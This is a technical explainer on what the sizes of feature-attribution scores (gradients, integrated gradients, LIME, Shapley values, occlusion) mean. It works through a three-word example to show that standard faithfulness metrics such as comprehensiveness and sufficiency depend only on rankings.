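# The size of feature-importance scores: what the numbers mean, what they should satisfy and how to test them

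## Importance scores and the information they can carry

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, or feature, a number called its attribution. A feature may be a word in a text, a pixel in an image or a column in a table. If a model estimates a 95% chance that a film review is favourable, an attribution method gives each word in the review a number, positive if the word raised the estimate and negative if it lowered it. The magnitude of an attribution is its size, as distinct from its sign and its place in the ranking.

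A user reading a list of importance scores wants to know "which features mattered, and by how much" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A ranking shows which features mattered most, but only the magnitudes could show by how much, and whether they do depends on the method, the baseline and the units. Zhou and Shah (2023), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ran into this problem when they built a method that searches directly for the explanation that scores best on a standard test. The search produces an order of features, but the test does not determine the size of their scores.

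### Attributions and baselines

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Let F be the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input and x′ a second input, the baseline. An attribution of the prediction F(x) relative to x′ is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and methods interpret it differently. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model around the input and reports its coefficients, while SHAP averages what a feature adds to many combinations of the others.

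Importance scores need a baseline because assigning credit or blame to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A model cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so the feature has to be replaced with something else, such as a black pixel, a blurred patch, the average value of a table column, or a value from a random row of the training data. With text, many researchers simply delete the word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as a division of the output itself.

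The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. The model, input and prediction are the same in both cases, and each pair of scores is correct for its own baseline.

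### A three-word example

Suppose a model rates how favourable a text of three words, A, B and C, is. We make a word absent by deleting it, so the baseline is the empty text. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in S are present, minus its output for the empty text. Three words give eight possible sets S.

| Words present | Output above baseline, v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.60 |
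| B | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 |
| A, B | 0.70 |
| A, C | 0.65 |
| B, C | 0.55 |
| A, B, C | 0.75 |

The marginal contribution of a word is the change in output when it joins a given set of other words. A adds 0.60 to the empty text but only 0.20 once B is there (0.70 − 0.50). B adds 0.50 to the empty text and 0.10 once A is there. The two are partly redundant, as two words of praise in one sentence might be. Features interact, as A and B do, when the marginal contribution of one depends on which others are present. C adds 0.05 in every case, so it does not interact with any other word.

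If a word's score is the amount it adds to the empty text, A, B and C score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. If the score is the amount the full text loses when the word is removed, they score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Both methods rank the words A, B, C. But the first makes A 1.2 times as important as B and twelve times as important as C, while the second makes it twice as important as B and four times as important as C.

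### Why no answer key exists

A developer can check a classifier's predictions against labels, but explanations have no labels, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. Zhou and Shah call evaluating the correctness of explanations "fundamentally ill-posed": people want an explanation because they do not know how the model reasons, so they have no record of that reasoning to compare the explanation with.

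Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation is right about the model. A skin cancer detector may respond to the marks that surgeons draw around a lesion, and an explanation that highlights those marks would look wrong to a doctor but correctly describe the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes a similar point about photographs, where the outline of a bird can't serve as the correct answer because the classifier may also use the background. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore separates the features that determine a label from the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship. Most evaluation work is about the model and aims to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

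The common way to test faithfulness is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of this test. When blacking out the top pixels makes the output fall sharply, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may not have been trained on images with blacked-out patches. They found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

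Another approach is to build a test case with a known answer. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and then inserted a word to match each label, such as "excellent" or "terrible", so that a model could do well only by using the inserted word. This shows which features matter but much less about how much they matter, and the grading tends to be limited to ranking too. Zhou and Shah checked whether the inserted words ranked near the top. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular models, also grades the ranking and warns that its results do not concern the quality of attribution magnitudes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) comes closer to grading magnitudes because it derives a numerical true attribution for every synthetic example, though two of its three measures (rank correlation and overlap among the top features) use only the order.

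A further difficulty with magnitudes is that complete knowledge of the model's outputs does not settle them. In the three-word example, the table of eight outputs covers every combination of the words, but it still supports two different lists of scores, and more data about the model would not help us choose between them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which set of formal requirements one prefers.

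### What a list of scores can tell

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard examples. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and any other numbers in the same order would carry the same information. Differences between Celsius temperatures are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Kelvin temperatures have a true zero, so their ratios are also meaningful, and only the unit is arbitrary. On an absolute scale, such as probability, the unit is fixed too, so any change to the numbers loses information.

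The scores 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 could be informative in any of these ways. Replacing them with 3, 2 and 1 preserves the order, but the gap between A and B is no longer twice the gap between B and C. Subtracting 0.15 from each preserves the gaps but makes B and C negative, as if they counted against the prediction. Multiplying each by ten keeps A's score at twice B's, but a reader who takes A's new score of 2 as an amount of probability will be badly misled.

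| Information | In the example | After any order-preserving change | After adding a constant | After multiplying by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A above B above C | kept | kept | kept |
| Sign | all three words raise the output | may be lost | may be lost | kept |
| Differences | gap A–B is twice gap B–C | may be lost | kept | proportions kept, sizes lost |
| Ratios | A counts twice as much as B | may be lost | lost | kept |
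| Absolute amounts | A is worth 0.20 of output | may be lost | lost | lost |

Stevens's scheme has no separate level for sign. Sign requires only a meaningful zero, so the order and signs of a list of scores can be meaningful even when the gaps and ratios between scores are arbitrary.

Statistics for comparing two lists of scores also differ in how much of this information they use. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), which deals with scores for training examples instead of input features, describes the choice between three of them. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Pearson's correlation is unchanged if one list is shifted or rescaled, while cosine similarity is unchanged by rescaling but not by shifting. Because rescaling affects none of the three, they can't detect scores that are all ten times too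 large.

Scores must also share a unit before their absolute amounts can be compared, and often they do not. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran SHAP and LIME on the same income predictions. The SHAP scores were in units of probability, while each LIME score was a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. These units are not directly comparable, so Patel converted each list of scores to shares of its total before comparing them. The same problem can arise within a single family of methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains two models whose outputs are on different scales, and treats only the rankings within each model as comparable.

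Patel's experiment also shows that the size of a feature's score can change substantially while the ranking of features barely changes. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, froze it, and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten age bands. Across 120 people, the typical change in SHAP's score for age was between 2.4 and 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP with a different random seed. Yet the median Spearman correlation between the new and original rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. A reader who looked only at which features ranked highest would usually have missed the change in age's score.

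The figure of 59 is so large partly because rerunning SHAP changes the scores so little. The shift itself was about 0.02 in probability, or 5% of the total attribution. Patel acknowledges that banding the ages also changes the model's input, so part of the shift is a correct response to that change. The experiment does show that a high rank correlation is not evidence of stable magnitudes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME failed a test of proportional response at rates of 33% to 70%, and that their magnitudes were poorly calibrated even where the order was right.

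### The problem as Zhou and Shah state it

Zhou and Shah designed their explainer for two popular metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how quickly the model's output falls as the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency measures how quickly it recovers as they are added back. Both depend only on the order of the features. The explainer therefore searches over orders, scores each feature by its rank in the best one it finds, and then shifts all the scores by the same constant so that as many as possible have the right sign.

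The results look like ordinary attributions. For the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", the sample output on the Zhou and Shah project page gives "beautiful" 9.5, "triumph" 8.5 and "its" 7.5. The scores are evenly spaced because every step is 1. In the three-word example, the best order under both metrics is A, B, C, and the scores would again be evenly spaced, no matter how far apart the words should be according to the table of outputs.

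Zhou and Shah acknowledge as a limitation that their explainer ranks features but does not show whether one is "only slightly or significantly more important than another", whereas almost all other methods return numerical values. They give four reasons for using only rankings. Orders are easier to search than values, little research has examined how useful the values are beyond the rankings, many popular toolkits show only the top few features by default, and popular metrics rarely take values into account. To them, the last point suggests that the field lacks guiding principles for what the values should be.

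These reasons are not equally strong. A toolkit's default display is evidence of habit, and a shortlist may be popular because it is easy to draw. The inference from metrics to principles is also too quick, because candidate principles existed that the popular metrics did not test for. Sundararajan and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that the scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline. They thought this clearly desirable where a model's output is used as a number, as in setting an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. Zhou and Shah were right about the metrics themselves, which are still used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution model directly on the image versions of these tests and relies on the fact that only the relative order of the scores affects the results. Meanwhile, magnitude-aware metrics, whose results can change when the scores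 change but their ranking does not, have come into use. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, reports one that tests whether the sizes of the scores agree with how the classifier's confidence responds.

Zhou and Shah foresaw two uses for such metrics once they became common. Developers could add them to the objective of the search, or they could leave the search alone and assign better numbers afterwards without changing the ranking, much as the existing shift does. Adding a magnitude-aware metric to the objective may change the ranking itself. For the three words, a later fix could return 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05, or 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, or any other numbers that keep A above B and B above C.

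## What the number means in each method

Zhou and Shah compared their explainer with five existing methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and occlusion. Each method calculates the size of a score differently, so a reader who sees 0.4 beside a word or a table column needs to know which method produced it. Below, F is the model's output, such as a probability.

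### Five definitions

The gradient is the slope of the output at the input:

gᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

A gradient is measured in units of output per unit of the feature. If a model estimates a probability partly from a person's age in years, a gradient of 0.4 for age means the probability rises at a rate of 0.4 per year at this input, so a hundredth of a year more would add about 0.004. It does not mean that age contributed 0.4 to the prediction. If we record age in months instead, the score drops to about 0.033 although the predictions stay the same. Age may then rank lower, because the other features keep their units.

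Words have no such unit. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and Zhou and Shah score a word by the length of the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding. The logit is the model's raw output before it is converted into a probability. A score of 0.4 means that a small change to the embedding can move the logit by at most 0.4 per unit of change. The score can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the prediction.

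The slope can also be close to zero for a feature that caused the whole change in output. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The feature raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve has levelled off by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to convert a slope into an amount of output, also gives 0.034.

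Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input, and then multiplying by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the levelled-off curve the result is 0.993, the whole change. Scores are now in the unit of the output. A score of 0.4 means that, as all the features move together from the baseline to the input, this feature's movement accounts for 0.4 units of the change in output. The straight line is one choice of path, and other paths between the same two points give the same total but can divide it differently among the features. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps, and too few steps will distort the sizes of the scores.

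LIME makes many copies z of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on them, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalizes complexity. For words, g is usually a weighted sum of on/off switches, and a word's score is its weight in that sum, in units of output. A score of 0.4 means that including the word adds 0.4 to the output of the linear model that best fits F's outputs for similar texts. The score describes F only as well as that linear model fits. For table columns, the score may be a slope, as in Patel's experiment.

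The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over every set S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features and v(S) is the output above baseline when only the features in S are present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when we add all the features one at a time in random order. So a score of 0.4 means that adding the feature raises the output by 0.4 on average over all orders. The feature may not raise the output by exactly 0.4 in any single order.

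Occlusion is the simplest of the five:

oᵢ = F(x) − F(x without feature i)

When a method scores each feature by removing it and leaving the rest in place, a score of 0.4 means that the removal lowers the output by 0.4. Anyone can check this by running the model once more without the feature. This method can understate the importance of redundant features. If a review calls a film great, superb and beautiful, deleting any one of the three words may barely change the output, so all three would get scores near zero.

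Sarpong and Commey complain that applied papers treat a feature's score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit. Of the five methods, only the gradient can generally be read this way, and only for small changes and for the model's output. A Shapley value of 0.4 for age does not mean that each additional year adds 0.4 to the prediction. Without further assumptions, none of the five methods shows what age causes outside the model.

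### Four sets of scores for three words

In the three-word example, occlusion gives A, B and C scores of 0.20 (0.75 − 0.55), 0.10 (0.75 − 0.65) and 0.05 (0.75 − 0.70). Adding each word alone to the empty text gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. Adding A, then B, then C raises the output from 0 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, so the gains are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05.

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds over all six orders. A adds 0.60 in the three orders where it comes before B and 0.20 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is (3 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.20)/6 = 0.40. B's is (3 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.10)/6 = 0.30. C adds 0.05 in every order, so its value is 0.05.

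| Score | A | B | C | A divided by B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Each word alone | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Gains in the order A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.75 |

Every row gives the same ranking, but A's score ranges from slightly higher than B's to six times as high. A's Shapley value is 0.40, even though A always adds either 0.60 or 0.20 to a set of words.

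The rows disagree because they treat the overlap between A and B differently. Alone, A adds 0.60 and B adds 0.50, which makes 1.10, but together they add only 0.70, so the overlap is 0.40. Scoring each word alone ignores the overlap. Occlusion subtracts all of it from both A and B. The Shapley value subtracts half of it from each, and adding the words in order subtracts all of it from B, which is added second. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) names three of these treatments. A pure effect leaves interactions out, a full effect includes every interaction the feature takes part in, and a partial effect, such as the Shapley value, shares each interaction equally among its members.

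The ranking can change depending on how we divide the overlap. If we add B first, then A, then C, the gains are 0.50 for B, 0.20 for A and 0.05 for C, and B moves to first place. Rankings can change in many more ways in larger models, and an earlier study that Sarpong and Commey cite found median rank correlations below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction.

Gradients need inputs that vary smoothly, and a word is either there or not. Suppose, though, that we could fade each word in from 0 to 1, and that the output followed

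0.60a + 0.50b + 0.05c − 0.40ab

This formula reproduces all eight outputs in the table. Its slopes at the full text are 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for A, 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C, the same as the occlusion scores. Integrated gradients averages the slopes as all three words fade in together, and gets 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, the same as the Shapley values. These matches come from the formula and would not hold in general, because a real network might respond quite differently to a half-strength embedding.

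### Approximations in different neighbourhoods

All five methods can be seen as versions of one procedure. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including these five, each find the linear model closest to F over some set of variations on the input. They differ in which variations they consider (the neighbourhood) and how they measure closeness (the loss). LIME, occlusion and the regression form of SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs by squared error. The gradient and integrated gradients compare slopes, the gradient in a vanishingly small region around the input and integrated gradients along the line from zero to the input.

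LIME's scores can depend on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user sets. In the three-word example, if LIME uses all eight texts with no complexity penalty, and each deleted word multiplies a text's weight by r, the best-fitting linear model gives A a score of 0.60 − 0.40/(1 + r) and B a score of 0.50 − 0.40/(1 + r), while C stays at 0.05.

| Neighbourhood | r | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
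| Widest: all eight texts count equally | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Narrower | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Narrowest: nearly all weight on the full text | close to 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |

So one setting takes LIME from the Shapley values to the occlusion scores without touching the order. (With other weights LIME can match the Shapley values in general. SHAP's regression form uses exactly those weights.)

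Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For the three words, that smallest error is 0.10, because no set of scores can fully account for the overlap. Actual methods can have larger errors. If we start from 0.75 and subtract the occlusion score of every deleted word, we get the right output for each single deletion, but 0.40 for the empty text, where the true value is 0. If we instead add up the scores for each word alone, we get the right output for single words, but 1.15 for the full text instead of 0.75.

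Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. The more important part of their result for magnitudes is that once someone has chosen the neighbourhood, the loss and the kind of simple model, the sizes are the values that make the simple model fit best.

Their framework also separates methods whose scores are on the scale of a slope from those whose scores are on the scale of a slope times the input. Take the linear model F = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ at the input (1, 40). The gradient is 2 and 0.1, so the first feature looks twenty times as important. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give 2 and 4, and the second feature comes out ahead. Both answers are correct: the output is more sensitive to the first feature, while the second supplies more of it. Han and colleagues saw this split when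 they explained 100 predictions of a linear model of life expectancy. The gradient recovered the model's weights, whereas the other four methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input. (Their version of LIME uses on/off switches even for table columns, unlike Patel's.)

The same split appears in test results. When Han and colleagues replaced unimportant features of a neural network's inputs with zero, the on/off methods and integrated gradients identified those features best, but the gradient did better when they added random noise instead.

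### Choices that change the sizes

In their taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: the value function (the output assigned to the model when only some features are present), the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and a conservation rule, which only methods that pass scores backwards through a network need. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share the first four. In their checklist, they also ask researchers to report the exact output explained and any change made to the scores before display.

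**Output.** Many researchers explain log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. Suppose the model gives the empty text a probability of 0.20, so the full text gets 0.95. In log-odds, the occlusion scores for A, B and C become 1.85, 1.21 and 0.75. A's score is now 1.5 times B's instead of twice, and C's is two fifths of A's instead of a quarter. C also now interacts with the other words. It adds 0.29 to the empty text but 0.75 when it comes last, because going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a much larger change in log-odds than going from 0.20 to 0.25.

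Occlusion keeps its order under this change, since the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. Other methods may change the order. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a test that explained the same generated token (a word or part of a word) by its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The three rankings of the prompt's tokens had Spearman correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The paper attributes this to differences in the gradients, which is plausible for the logit. But at a single input, the gradients of a probability and of its logarithm differ only by a factor common to all tokens, which can't change their order. The lowest correlation, 0.47, is for that pair, so something else must contribute, perhaps averaging gradients over inputs where the factor varies. Because the choice of output can affect the ranking,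 comparisons between methods need a common output, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* requires one for all the methods it applies to a given model.

**Baseline.** Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on its being black. The choice of baseline can also affect the sign of a score as well as its magnitude. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs for most features.

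To represent an absent word, Zhou and Shah delete it, but they list alternatives, such as a placeholder for an unknown word, a zero embedding, or a word predicted by a language model. Each would produce a different table of eight outputs for the three words, so every method would give different scores.

For table data, the main dispute is about correlated features. Suppose a model's output is the first of two columns, and the second column always holds the same value as the first. The average value is 0 and this person has a 1. An interventional value function fills in an absent column from other people's records, ignoring the columns still present. This gives Shapley values of 1 and 0, but it tests the model on combinations that never occur. A conditional value function fills in the absent column with values that fit the columns still present. Either column then reveals the other, so the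 scores are ½ and ½, and the second column gets credit even though the model ignores it. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers on both sides and ask authors to state which version they used. For table data, they currently recommend reporting the interventional version of TreeSHAP (an exact form of SHAP for tree-based models) by default, and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is a meaningful part of the data's structure, for instance because two columns are functionally related.

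**Display.** Software often rescales scores before showing them. Dividing by the largest score turns the occlusion scores into 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which keeps the ratios but hides the top word's original score of 0.20. Stretching the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives 1, 0.33 and 0, which makes A appear three times as important as B, while C appears to have no importance. Taking absolute values removes the signs and can change the order.

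Rescaling does not make the methods agree either. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), a study of models of relational databases, warns that explainers may give a column similar ranks but very different scores. When scores were normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, most explainers followed similar curves on regression tasks, but Mask Learning gave high scores to a wider range of columns.

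### How far a deletion moves the model, and in which direction

An occlusion score results from a change inside the model, which Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They wanted to know whether an open model can stand in for a closed one, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They gave eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families true-or-false questions about short passages. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed.

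A model's final internal state is a long list of numbers, z, and the log-odds are the projection of z onto a fixed direction u. If a deletion moves the state by Δz, the occlusion score is therefore

‖Δz‖ × ‖u‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and u. For a given model and task ‖u‖ is constant, so the score depends on how far the deletion moves the state and how far that movement bears on the answer. A long movement at right angles to u scores zero, and a short one along u can score highly. Most movements were close to a right angle.

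Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models using the squared correlation r², which is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. They could compare internal movements only for the five models they ran themselves.

| Quantity | Median r², whole prompt | Median r², passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | – |
| Occlusion scores, whole sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |
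| Occlusion scores, single words | 0.168 | – |
| Distance moved | 0.843 | 0.599 |
| Alignment with the answer | 0.201 | 0.137 |

The paper's own checks weaken the conclusion that models agree about how much a sentence matters but disagree about which way it pushes. Deleting the instructions at the start of a prompt moves every model a long way, whatever the passage is about. When the researchers shuffled the distances among segments with the same role and position, an r² of 0.681 remained, so most of the original 0.843 has nothing to do with content. The figure of 0.599 for the passage is better evidence that models agree about how much a sentence matters, since the same shuffle left only 0.046. Models can also agree more closely on scores than on alignment. For the same five models, scores for passage sentences had an r² of 0.394, well above the 0.137 for alignment.

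The gap between predictions and occlusion scores also shrinks when the questions are split by correct answer, because much of the 0.718 reflects agreement on whether the answer is true or false. For questions whose correct answer is "true", the figures are 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for scores. For the "false" questions, they are 0.407 and 0.429.

These figures are unaffected by differences in scale between models, which are large. GPT-4.1's log-odds reach more than 30 in absolute value, while those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama stay below 10. A score of 4 is therefore a large effect for Llama and a modest one for GPT-4.1, and agreement on raw sizes can only be lower than the table suggests.

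Within a single model, the sizes of the scores can be more stable than their ranking. When Chlenski and colleagues ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same prompts, the scores from different runs had an ordinary correlation of 0.953 but a rank correlation of 0.869. Many sentences scored close to zero, so a tiny fluctuation could change their order. Patel found the reverse with age bands, where the score for age changed but the ranking hardly did.

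## How the standard metrics discard magnitude

The four lists of scores for A, B and C rank the words in the same order, but A's score ranges from 1.2 to six times B's. All four lists get the same results on the standard faithfulness tests because each test uses the scores only to rank the features or to select a set of top features.

### Removing and restoring features

Several of these tests go back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), a study of heatmaps for image classifiers. The study divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, sorted the squares by their heatmap scores, and replaced the first 100 with random pixels, one square at a time, which changed 15.7% of the image. It rated a heatmap as better if the classifier's output fell faster.

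Comprehensiveness applies the same idea to text. Let f be the model's output, L the number of words, and x̃⁽ˡ⁾ the text without its l highest-scoring words. Zhou and Shah define comprehensiveness as

κ = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x̃⁽ˡ⁾)], for l = 0 to L

In the three-word example, the loss is 0 when no words are removed. Removing A leaves 0.55, a loss of 0.20. Removing B as well leaves 0.05, a loss of 0.70, and removing all three words gives a loss of 0.75. The four losses sum to 1.65, so their average is 0.4125. A higher value is better.

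Sufficiency starts from the empty text and puts the words back, highest score first. If x̂⁽ˡ⁾ contains only the top l words, then

σ = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x̂⁽ˡ⁾)], for l = 0 to L

The gaps are 0.75 for the empty text, 0.15 with A restored, 0.05 with A and B restored, and 0 for the full text. Sufficiency is their average, 0.2375, and a lower value is better.

The scores enter these calculations only when we sort the words, before the model processes a single shortened text. Occlusion's 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 sort into A, B, C, and so do the Shapley values, the scores for each word alone and the gains in the order A, B, C. All four lists therefore get 0.4125 and 0.2375, as do the evenly spaced scores 3, 2 and 1. Only a different order can change the result:

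| Order, highest score first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4125 | 0.2375 |
| B, A, C | 0.3875 | 0.2625 |
| A, C, B | 0.3000 | 0.2500 |
| C, A, B | 0.2625 | 0.3875 |
| B, C, A | 0.2500 | 0.3000 |
| C, B, A | 0.2375 | 0.4125 |

The sufficiency of each order equals the comprehensiveness of the reverse order, because keeping the top words is the same as removing the bottom ones.

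Deletion and insertion, the image versions, average the output itself instead of the loss. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write deletion as

1/L × Σ f(x without its top k features), for k = 1 to L

For the three words, the deletion score is (0.55 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.20 and the insertion score is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.75)/3 = 0.68. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good. Sorting the features again discards the magnitudes of their importance scores. Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting after masking 15% of the pixels, because images look less like real ones as more pixels are masked. The order of the remaining 85% therefore has no effect either.

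### Selecting the top features

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models, first defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency for rationales, which are selected snippets of text without scores. To test word scores in the same way, it selected the k highest-scoring words as the rationale, where k was the average length of the snippets human annotators marked. This selection discards the scores' magnitudes and the order of the words within the top k. With k = 2, for example, the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C get the same result.

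DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the results over five cuts, at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In a 200-word text, the cuts come after the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. The order among the words ranked 41st to 100th therefore makes no difference, nor does the order among the bottom hundred. The paper itself describes the averaged measures as scoring "a particular token ordering".

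### Decision flips and rank correlations

Two further tests depend only on whether the predicted class changes. The first removes the highest-scoring word and checks whether the class changes. The second removes words in descending order of score and reports the fraction removed when the class changes. Suppose again that the empty text has a probability of 0.20, and that the model classifies a text as favourable when the probability is above 0.5. Removing A leaves a probability of 0.75, so the first test records no change. Removing B as well leaves 0.25, so the second test gives 2/3.

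These tests discard the scores when they pick the top word or sort the words, and they discard most of the effect of each removal when they reduce the output to a class. For the three words, no single deletion flips the class, so every possible explanation fails the first test. The second test gives 2/3 to the two orders that put C last and 1 to the other four.

Deletion rank correlation initially keeps more information. It removes each word on its own, records the loss in output, and compares the losses with the scores. The losses for the three words are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which would be enough to check whether A should count twice as much as B. But the comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces both lists with ranks, so any scores that put the words in the order A, B, C get a perfect 1. Swapping A and B lowers the result to 0.5, and so does swapping B and C, even though the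 losses for A and B are twice as far apart as those for B and C.

| Test | Step that discards the values | Result for the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | sorting | 0.4125 |
| Sufficiency | sorting | 0.2375 |
| Deletion | sorting | 0.20 |
| Insertion | sorting | 0.68 |
| Class flip after removing the top word | selecting the top word | no flip |
| Fraction removed before the class flips | sorting | 2/3 |
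| Deletion rank correlation | converting scores and losses to ranks | 1 |

### Value-agnostic metrics

Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic if it gives the same result to any two explanations that rank the features in the same way. Formally, the rank of feature l is the number of features whose score is no higher than its own:

r(x_l) = |{eᵢ : eᵢ ≤ e_l}|

The most important of L features has rank L, and the least important has rank 1 if there are no ties. A metric m is value-agnostic if m(x, e) = m(x, e′) whenever e and e′ produce the same ranks.

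Comprehensiveness is value-agnostic because its formula uses the explanation only to build the shortened texts x̃⁽⁰⁾ to x̃⁽ᴸ⁾, and the ranks alone determine which words are missing from each. Two explanations with the same ranks therefore produce the same texts, so the model gives the same outputs and the averages are equal. The same proof works for sufficiency, with words restored instead of removed. The difference between the two measures is also value-agnostic, since both measures are.

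There are L! ways to order L features, so a value-agnostic metric can give at most L! different results for an input, assuming that no features tie or that a fixed rule breaks the ties. The limit is six for three words and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for 19 words, the average sentence length in Zhou and Shah's experiments. The second number is too large to check every order, but it is finite, while infinitely many lists of scores share each order. Adding a constant to all the scores, multiplying them by ten or, if they are positive, squaring them will not change the result of any value-agnostic metric.

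### Why the tests use rankings

A ranking lets researchers compare methods whose scores have no common unit. For example, a gradient per year of age and a Shapley value in units of probability can both rank age first. A metric that compared the raw scores with changes in output would penalise the gradient for its units, even if the gradient ranked the features perfectly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes another difference between attribution methods, which is that some give both positive and negative scores and others only non-negative ones.

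DeYoung and colleagues also had practical reasons for using top-k selection. It let them use one test for both kinds of model in their benchmark, those that select snippets and those that score every word. It also took little compute, because the model has to process only a few shortened texts instead of one for every word.

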